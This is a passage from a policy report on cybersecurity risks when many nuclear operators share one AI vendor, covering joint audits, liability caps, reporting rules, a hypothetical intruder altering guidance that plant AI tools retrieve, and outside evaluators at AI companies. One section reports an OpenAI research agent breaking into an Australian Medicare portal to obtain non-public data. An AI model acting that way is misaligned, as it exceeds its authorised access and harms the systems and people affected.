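British nuclear companies have tried something similar. *Enhancing Supply Chain Cyber Assurance in the Nuclear Sector*, by Melekwe, Smith and Rouncefield, describes a working group that adapted a Ministry of Defence system for checking suppliers. The buyer answers seven questions about a contract, including whether the supplier will store data electronically, pass classified information to subcontractors, connect to the buyer's network or handle sensitive nuclear information. The answers set a risk level, which determines the security measures the supplier needs.

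The supplier then fills in a common questionnaire. If the supplier falls short in ways it can fix, the buyer adds an improvement plan to the contract along with standard security clauses. A supplier that fails outright can't win the contract.

The group tried the risk questions on tenders for 11 contracts. The tenders contained inconsistent information, and some purchasing staff couldn't complete the assessment without help from security specialists. The sensitivity of the information in a contract was also hard to judge. These problems would probably be worse with an AI tool, because nobody knows in advance what staff will upload or ask.

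None of the 11 contracts reached even a moderate risk level. Melekwe and colleagues suggest that high-risk contracts may be rare, which is plausible, but 11 is a small sample. The questions also cover only one contract at a time and don't include how many other operators use the supplier. An AI vendor could therefore get a low risk score at every site in the country without anyone noticing that all of them depended on it.

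Melekwe and colleagues recommend that the group map critical suppliers and their subcontractors across all its members and avoid relying on a single source where possible. This map would be a voluntary version of a regulator's register.

### NUPIC and shared audits

Nuclear operators already share audits of the companies that make their safety equipment. All US nuclear utilities and several foreign ones formed the Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation (NUPIC) in 1989, according to NRC's *Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation (NUPIC) and Industry Interactions*. Before that, if a valve maker had 30 nuclear customers, each might have sent its own auditors to ask much the same questions.

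A supplier needs at least five nuclear customers to qualify for a NUPIC audit, according to BIC Magazine's *Conco's division gets on NUPIC supplier approval list*. One utility leads the audit. Larson's *Audit Team & Supplier Interface* (2022) explains that the audit leader normally agrees a date with the supplier six to eight months ahead. Ninety days before the audit, every member gets a notice and a draft worksheet, so utilities can raise any problems they have had with the supplier. Afterwards, any nuclear utility that reviews and accepts the audit can use the supplier.

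According to an NRC presentation, the industry committed in 1990 to performance-based audits, which examine how a supplier designs, makes and tests its products as well as its paperwork. An older NRC presentation says that NUPIC tracked suppliers between audits, using sources such as inspections of delivered goods, and reported three times a year. NUPIC also tracked how well its members carried out audits.

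The NRC relies on this system and observes selected audits to make sure it still works. In the 2025 fiscal year, its staff observed only one NUPIC audit and carried out 13 vendor inspections of their own, according to an NRC newsletter.

#### Whether NUPIC covers AI vendors

NUPIC audits suppliers of safety-related parts and services, and suppliers of ordinary commercial products that operators want to use for safety-related work. Like Part 21, these audits don't cover document assistants but might cover an AI tool for safety calculations. There seems to be no public record of a NUPIC audit of Atomic Canyon, Nuclearn or any other AI vendor.

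NUPIC could probably extend its scope to both companies, because each is likely to have at least five nuclear customers. Skill is the harder problem, because few of NUPIC's auditors are likely to know how to test tenant separation or inspect a model's training records, though they know how to judge a factory's quality controls. Utilities typically audit a supplier every three years, and an AI vendor might change its model ten times in that period. Tracking changes between audits would therefore matter more for AI vendors than for other suppliers, and a change of model or cloud host could trigger an extra check.

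Contractors that run US Energy Department sites also share supplier evaluations, through the Energy Facility Contractors Group, because several of them kept evaluating the same companies (EFCOG, 2021). Conexus Nuclear's *CANIAC Program* describes how suppliers of CANDU reactors, the Canadian design, jointly audit their own suppliers. AI vendors could copy that arrangement. A start-up can't send auditors into a cloud host, but ten vendors that rent from the same host might at least get better answers if they asked together.

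#### When a shared audit is wrong

Suppose a thorough joint audit of a vendor with 20 customers has an 80 percent chance of finding a serious flaw. There is then a 20 percent chance that the audit misses the flaw and all 20 operators wrongly trust the vendor.

Separate audits wouldn't necessarily do better. If 20 operators each did a small, independent audit with a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one found it would be about 88 percent. But small audits, like acceptance tests, tend to overlap, so the real figure would be lower. The operator that found the flaw would also have to tell the other 19. Joint audits therefore seem worthwhile, particularly if the next one uses different people and methods.

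Shared suppliers have misled many customers for long periods in the past. In 2016 France's nuclear regulator announced that Areva had found irregularities in the manufacturing records of about 400 parts from its Le Creusot forge, some dating from the 1960s. The forge had supplied plants in several countries, including the United States, and inspectors had missed the problem for decades. Each customer had to check its own parts, although irregular records don't necessarily mean that a part is weak.

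### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Nuclear auditors would have trouble getting access to a large AI developer, but other outsiders have recently gained it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

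Anthropic can't veto METR's reports under the new terms, but it can require redactions. For an earlier review of an August risk report, it could have blocked publication or removed any passage. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but in November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR was allowed to disclose this and to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe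 from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

OpenAI's arrangements seem narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations, including METR. Another of the four, the research nonprofit Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, to study a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full results. Transluce takes no payment and says its staff don't have employee-like access.

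Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people at OpenAI for four months. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported that the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

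These evaluators mostly study how models behave and how the companies manage the risks. None appears to be checking whether one customer's documents are safe from other customers, so a nuclear operator shouldn't treat their reports as audits of its own supplier. But some of their contract terms would suit a joint nuclear audit. For example, the auditors could have the right to reveal what the vendor kept from them. Because the full report would contain details an intruder would want, it could go only to member operators and the regulator, with a short version for the public.

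### Liability

The threat of paying damages normally gives a company a reason to be careful, but nuclear law largely removes that threat for vendors in the worst accidents. The main international conventions make the operator alone liable for damage a nuclear accident does to others, even if it was not at fault. If a tampered AI tool contributed to a release of radiation, the people harmed would claim against the operator, not the AI vendor.

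The United States gets a similar result through insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, an injured person may be able to sue a supplier, but the operators' insurance pays, because it covers anyone who could be liable. The insurance and a shared fund from all US reactor owners together provide about $16 billion.

Governments had good reasons for this. Victims don't need to work out which of a thousand suppliers made the mistake, and insurers don't have to cover the same accident repeatedly. Small suppliers might also refuse nuclear work if one faulty part could ruin them. India tried to keep more liability on suppliers with a 2010 law that let operators recover money from them for defective equipment or services. Foreign reactor makers were reluctant to sell on those terms, and India dropped the provision in a new law in December 2025.

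Under the conventions, an operator can still recover money from a supplier if their written contract expressly allows it. An AI vendor has good reason to refuse such a clause, and a start-up that accepted it couldn't pay for a serious accident. The operator can also pursue an individual who intended to cause the damage, which would include an intruder.

#### Liability caps

Most of the harm an AI vendor could plausibly cause falls outside these rules. Stolen documents, an unnecessary shutdown or a month of checking maintenance records don't involve a release of radiation, so ordinary contract law applies. Software vendors commonly limit what they owe a customer to about a year's fees and exclude lost revenue, sometimes with a higher limit for data breaches.

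Suppose 20 operators each pay a vendor $500,000 a year, and a compromise costs each of them $5 million, or $100 million in total. If each contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the vendor owes them at most $10 million altogether.

Suppose the vendor could spend $1 million a year on security and cut its yearly chance of such a compromise from 3 percent to 1 percent. That would save the operators $2 million a year on average, so the spending would be worthwhile. But the vendor would save only $200,000 in damages, so it wouldn't spend the money unless it had some other reason.

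Raising the cap helps only if the vendor can pay. With a $5 million cap, it would owe its customers $100 million after the same compromise, which could bankrupt a start-up. Insurance may not cover that amount, because a policy usually has one overall limit for all claims in a year. A $10 million policy might cover a mistake that affected one plant, but 20 plants with claims from the same break-in would have to share it. Operators should ask how much the insurance would pay if all the vendor's customers claimed at once.

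The vendor also has reason to be careful because it could lose its customers. If all 20 left, it would lose $10 million a year in fees. Contract terms shared by all the operators could strengthen this threat by giving each one the right to leave after a serious compromise, but they could also tempt the vendor to hide a compromise. The terms should therefore be much harsher on a vendor that conceals a compromise than on one that reports it promptly, for example by removing the liability cap only if the vendor conceals it.

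## Detecting a compromise and disconnecting a supplier at many sites

A contract can require an AI vendor to warn its customers within 24 hours of suspecting a compromise, but that deadline starts only once someone suspects one. Several organisations may each see one early sign and dismiss it. The response could then involve dozens of plants. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), which quotes IEEE Spectrum, reports that nearly all 94 US reactors could adopt AI this year and that most did.

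### One vendor, five operators, twelve plants

Suppose five operators with 12 plants between them use the same hosted document assistant. On day 0 an intruder steals a vendor administrator's login. The intruder copies another plant's records each day and changes a few passages in the guidance that all 12 plants search. The timings below are invented.

| Step | What the vendor knows | What the operators know | What delay allows |
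|---|---|---|---|
| First sign, day 9 | A customer has complained about a wrong answer | One engineer has seen the wrong answer; an administrator at another operator has seen the vendor's account open files at 3 a.m. | The intruder copies more plants' records |
| Confirmation, day 12 | Someone has misused an administrator's login | Nothing more | The intruder steals further logins |
| Notice, day 13 | Which customers' files the login could open | All five know of the compromise, if they read the message | Staff keep using altered passages |
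| Withdrawal of access, days 13–14 | It has closed the stolen login | Which of their own tokens they have cancelled | The intruder returns through a token that somebody missed |
| Site checks, days 14–30 | Which passages changed, and when | Which jobs relied on them | Technicians carry out wrong instructions |
| Return to service, from day 30 | It has rebuilt the index | Their own test results | Any flaw the vendor missed exposes everyone again |

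The regulator doesn't appear in the table because it may know nothing until an operator calls, probably on day 13 at the earliest.

On day 9 the engineer corrects the answer from the plant's manual and keeps working, because AI tools are known to make mistakes. The vendor's support desk files the complaint as a quality problem. The administrator at the other operator asks whether the vendor's staff were working that night and waits for a reply. If one person at the vendor had seen both the complaint and the question, the investigation might have started with a much better lead. Support staff could send the security team any complaint about an answer that contradicts the publisher's copy of a document.

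A vendor that suspects a compromise must choose between suspending the service and investigating first. Suppose a three-day suspension costs each of 12 plants $20,000 a day, or $720,000 in total. If there is a compromise, waiting three days exposes three more plants, at a cost of $5 million each. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance of a compromise is more than about 5 percent. If losing the tool cost each plant $250,000 a day, that threshold would rise to 60 percent. The vendor may want stronger evidence before suspending, because the operators bear most of the $15 million loss, while the vendor has to explain any false alarm to all its customers.

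An intruder with access to the vendor's email could read its warning to customers, or send them a false one that tells them to install an "urgent fix". Customers should therefore confirm any notice by calling the vendor at a number they already have.

Both the supplier and its customers have to act to withdraw access. Some Drift customers had to cancel their own keys, and plant operators would also need to switch off remote support accounts and automatic updates. They should save the logs before anyone wipes a machine. If a plant runs the tool on site, disconnecting it from the internet isn't enough, because the local copy would still contain the altered passages.

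The site checks take longest. If staff at one plant asked 300 questions a day for 13 days, they received 3,900 answers, and if one in 100 went into a procedure or work order, someone has to find and check 39 documents. The vendor can narrow the search by listing the altered passages and the questions that retrieved them, but only if it still has the logs. A contract that makes the vendor delete logs quickly protects the plant's data but makes this search harder, so an operator may want to keep its own record of answers used in plant work. Staff should start with jobs that haven't been done yet, since they can still stop those.

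The operators may also finish at different times. If one reconnects early, the others can learn from what it finds, as in a staged release, but they still need to run their own tests.

### How OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

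OpenAI had asked the internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another institute, the agent hacked the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, at 2.42 a.m. Canberra time, it emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public.

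Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff began checking the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the flaw nine days after the email.

The breach went unreported for 83 days, including at least 29 after OpenAI had documented it. A rule requiring the company to report within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened that delay by about four weeks, but it wouldn't have affected the first 54 days. Australian agencies hadn't detected the breach either, so without OpenAI's review it might never have been found.

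Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable, according to *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026). That Associated Press story dates the breach to 18 July, but the released documents and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) date it to June. Officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, 12 days after the email. Three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

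The harm seems to have been small. The government closed the portal and said the agent had accessed no personal information. Services Australia was also a victim of OpenAI's agent rather than a customer with a contract and a named contact, so a specialised nuclear vendor should find it easier to reach its customers. But a model developer two tiers down may not know which plants use its model, and its warning could easily end up in an inbox like the one in Canberra.

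### Reporting deadlines

#### NRC cyber events

Once a US plant discovers a serious cyberattack, it has very little time to report it. The NRC rule 10 CFR 73.77 appears in eCFR's *Cyber security event notifications*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations. As the rule stood in July 2026, an operator had to telephone the NRC within:

- one hour of discovering an attack that harmed safety, security or emergency preparedness functions;
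- four hours of discovering an attack that could have harmed them, or one that someone with access to the protected systems started or may have started;
- eight hours of receiving information that may indicate intelligence gathering or planning for an attack on those systems.

Operators follow up with a written report within 60 days for the one-hour events and the two kinds of four-hour event listed here. They can retract a report that turns out not to meet the threshold, so they have little reason to wait until they are certain before reporting.

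A compromised office AI tool normally wouldn't trigger the one-hour or four-hour reporting duties, because it runs on the business network. It might if its advice led a technician to put a wrong setting into protected equipment. Whether the eight-hour duty applies is less clear, because someone who steals drawings of a plant's protected network may be planning an attack on it, but a thief who takes all of a vendor's files may only want a ransom. Calling the FBI about the theft triggers a separate four-hour report only if the event relates to the plant's cybersecurity programme for protected systems.

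NRC's *Cybersecurity Event Notifications* describes a method for sorting events that can help operators make this judgement, and the agency also accepts one from the trade association NEI. Consistent methods help, but they could also lead all of a vendor's customers to conclude that they needn't report.

The rule doesn't bind suppliers, so a vendor could wait a month to tell its customers without violating it. The operators' reporting deadlines would start only when they found out. The rule also doesn't require the NRC to warn other plants, though it could. The NRC says its June 2026 security proposal also covers event notifications, so the requirements may change.

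One incident at a utility can also require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions, as Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) notes. The same few people may have to write those reports while trying to disconnect the vendor.

#### Part 21

10 CFR Part 21, the defect rule for parts and services on which reactor safety depends, works much better for finding every affected plant. Under eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, a supplier that finds a departure from its contract's technical requirements has 60 days to work out whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. If so, the supplier's staff must tell a senior officer within five working days. Once told, the officer must notify the NRC within two days, and a written report is due within 30 days.

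The report must include the number and location of the defective components at every facility, as far as the supplier knows. Suppliers can provide this because they keep a record of purchasers for ten years. A supplier that can't evaluate the problem itself must tell its purchasers or the affected plants within five working days of realising this. The NRC publishes the reports by year, back to 1995, in *Part 21 Reports*.

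The limits of 60 days, five working days and two days add up to about 69 days, which is slow for a computer intrusion. The 60 days start only when someone completes the paperwork that identifies the problem, and the supplier can take even longer if it sends the NRC an interim report. The rule does tell suppliers to evaluate problems as soon as practicable, but an intrusion, unlike most faulty relays, may get worse while engineers study it.

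A document assistant falls outside Part 21, but an AI program for safety calculations might not. An operator can sometimes test an ordinary commercial product and accept it for safety-related use, a process called dedication. Whoever dedicates the product then has the duty to report its defects. If ten operators each dedicated the same AI program, each would have that duty, but only the vendor would have a complete list of customers. Commercial suppliers may report a defect voluntarily.

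#### Europe and the United Kingdom

European deadlines are longer than the NRC's, but some of them bind vendors directly.

| Rules | Who reports | First deadlines | Would a compromised office AI tool count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 | Electricity companies; many cloud and managed services | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Yes, if the actual or possible disruption or damage is serious enough |
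| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The product's manufacturer | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Yes, if attackers exploit a flaw in a covered product or an incident severely affects its security |
| UK nuclear security regulations, 2003 | Site operators; contractors that hold sensitive nuclear information | 24 hours | If the incident involves sensitive nuclear information or site security |
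| UK NIS Regulations | Other essential services | 72 hours | Mostly not at nuclear plants |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Those services and more of their suppliers | 24 hours, then 72 | Not yet law |

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to what a nuclear operator needs, because manufacturers must also inform affected users. However, it doesn't specify how many hours they have to do so, and it mostly doesn't apply to tools that exist only as a hosted service.

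Reporting thresholds can hide a problem shared by several sites. In July 2026, suspected Iranian hackers disabled a non-nuclear British power plant that was far too small to have a legal duty to report the attack. A government source called the plant "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid's capacity, in a Times report summarised by nuclear-news' *Iranian cyberattack on power plant was a 'warning shot'* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still learned of the attack. But if a vendor's compromise causes minor trouble at 12 sites and each site measures only its own loss, all 12 may fall below the reporting threshold.

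#### The Paris Call

AI companies have also promised to share warnings voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits them to sharing information and to early warning systems. The signatories also recognise the value of "timely information" on serious cyber incidents and incidents in which people lose control of an AI.

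The declaration sets no deadline and doesn't define "timely", so it's hard to tell whether OpenAI's 29 days would have broken it. It mentions sharing between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies, but not between AI companies and their customers, so a nuclear operator might be the last to hear. The signatories promise only to explore whether a further "cooperation mechanism" would help.

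In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, and that Google, Meta, China and the United States have not signed it. The criticism seems fair on incident reporting. Still, several signatories supply models or cloud services to other AI vendors, and an agreed way to classify incidents would make their warnings easier to act on.

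### When the response causes an outage

Disconnecting a compromised vendor protects its customers, but they all lose the service at once. Something similar happened to the US Air Force in November 2026, after it discovered that hackers had entered Cloud One, which hosts most of its computer systems. Oliveira (2026) reports in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship cloud computing platform* that the discovery blocked updates and fixes and that some staff lost their administrator rights during the investigation. These disruptions from the response were the first visible damage. It was unclear whether the hackers had taken anything.

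#### CrowdStrike, July 2024

A shared product can fail on this scale without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, many machines had crashed and couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Some repairs required recovery keys stored on other computers that had also crashed. There seems to be no public report that the outage shut down a reactor, and little public detail about how it affected nuclear operators' offices.

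#### Why the reactor stays safe

A reactor's protection system doesn't use the AI tools on the business network, so it works the same way without them. Losing the tools disrupts maintenance and paperwork. Planners search by hand, reviewers take longer to approve procedures, and less urgent jobs are postponed.

Delays can still stop a plant from producing power. A US reactor's licence limits how long it may run with certain safety equipment out of service, commonly three days for a backup diesel generator. If slower paperwork delayed a repair past the limit, the operator would normally have to shut the reactor down, which is safe but expensive. The general plant rules in the eCFR give operators four hours to report the start of such a shutdown, so the NRC might learn of the shutdown before it learns of the AI vendor's compromise.

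Most US plants refuel in spring or autumn, when demand for electricity is lower, so losing a vendor in April could delay several of them at once. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in sales for each extra day it stays shut down.

#### Fallbacks

The simplest fallback is for staff to use the original records and an ordinary keyword search. That works only if the operator kept both when it bought the AI tool, and if staff remember how to use them. A plant could test this by switching the assistant off for one day every few months. It should also keep current copies of its most important procedures on paper or on a computer that doesn't depend on the vendor.

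Benjamin and Hoff recommend keeping encrypted, offline backups and regularly testing that staff can restore them. For an AI tool, the operator also needs to know which backups predate the compromise. In the hypothetical case, restoring last week's copy of the index would bring back the altered passages. Smith, in *How International Collaboration Keeps the World Safe from Cyberthreats*, describes nuclear standards under which plants should plan for detection, response and recovery as well as prevention, so that necessary functions can return after an attack partly succeeds.

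A second AI vendor is a weaker fallback than it looks, because it may rent from the same cloud host as the first and all 12 plants might ask it for help on the same morning. Staff who have lost their usual assistant may also paste plant documents into public chatbots, which would create a new exposure while the plants are still responding to the compromise. Managers should tell staff on the first day what they may use instead.

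### Exercises and information sharing

Benjamin and Hoff want British nuclear operators to share threat information through recognised partnerships such as the NCSC's, and argue that working together would help operators with monitoring, supplier audits and response exercises. North American electricity companies already practise together in GridEx, a large exercise held every two years.

An exercise about an AI vendor could start with an email at 2.42 a.m. and measure how long each operator takes to find the email, cancel the vendor's tokens and list the documents the tool could access. Joint exercises can also reveal conflicts that no operator would find alone. For example, five operators may have hired the same incident investigators and each expect them to arrive first. The vendor should take part because it has the logs.

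Operators and vendors often have reasons to keep quiet during an incident. The vendor may lose customers or face lawsuits, and an early statement may be wrong. A public description of an unrepaired flaw can help other attackers, and police may ask for silence while they track the intruder. An operator may have signed a confidentiality clause or fear bad publicity about nuclear safety. Some details of a plant's security are legally secret. In Australia, Albanese said that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Considering charges may be justified, but it could also make lawyers at other companies more cautious about reporting a breach that nobody else has noticed.

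A 2015 US law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, so lawyers may be reluctant to rely on it.

Many of these concerns are about public announcements, but operators can protect themselves without one. An industry body such as INPO could send a private warning to every customer within hours, with instructions to cancel tokens and stop using answers from a certain date. The warning has to name the vendor so that the other operators know what to disconnect, but it can leave out which plant noticed the problem and how the intruder got in.
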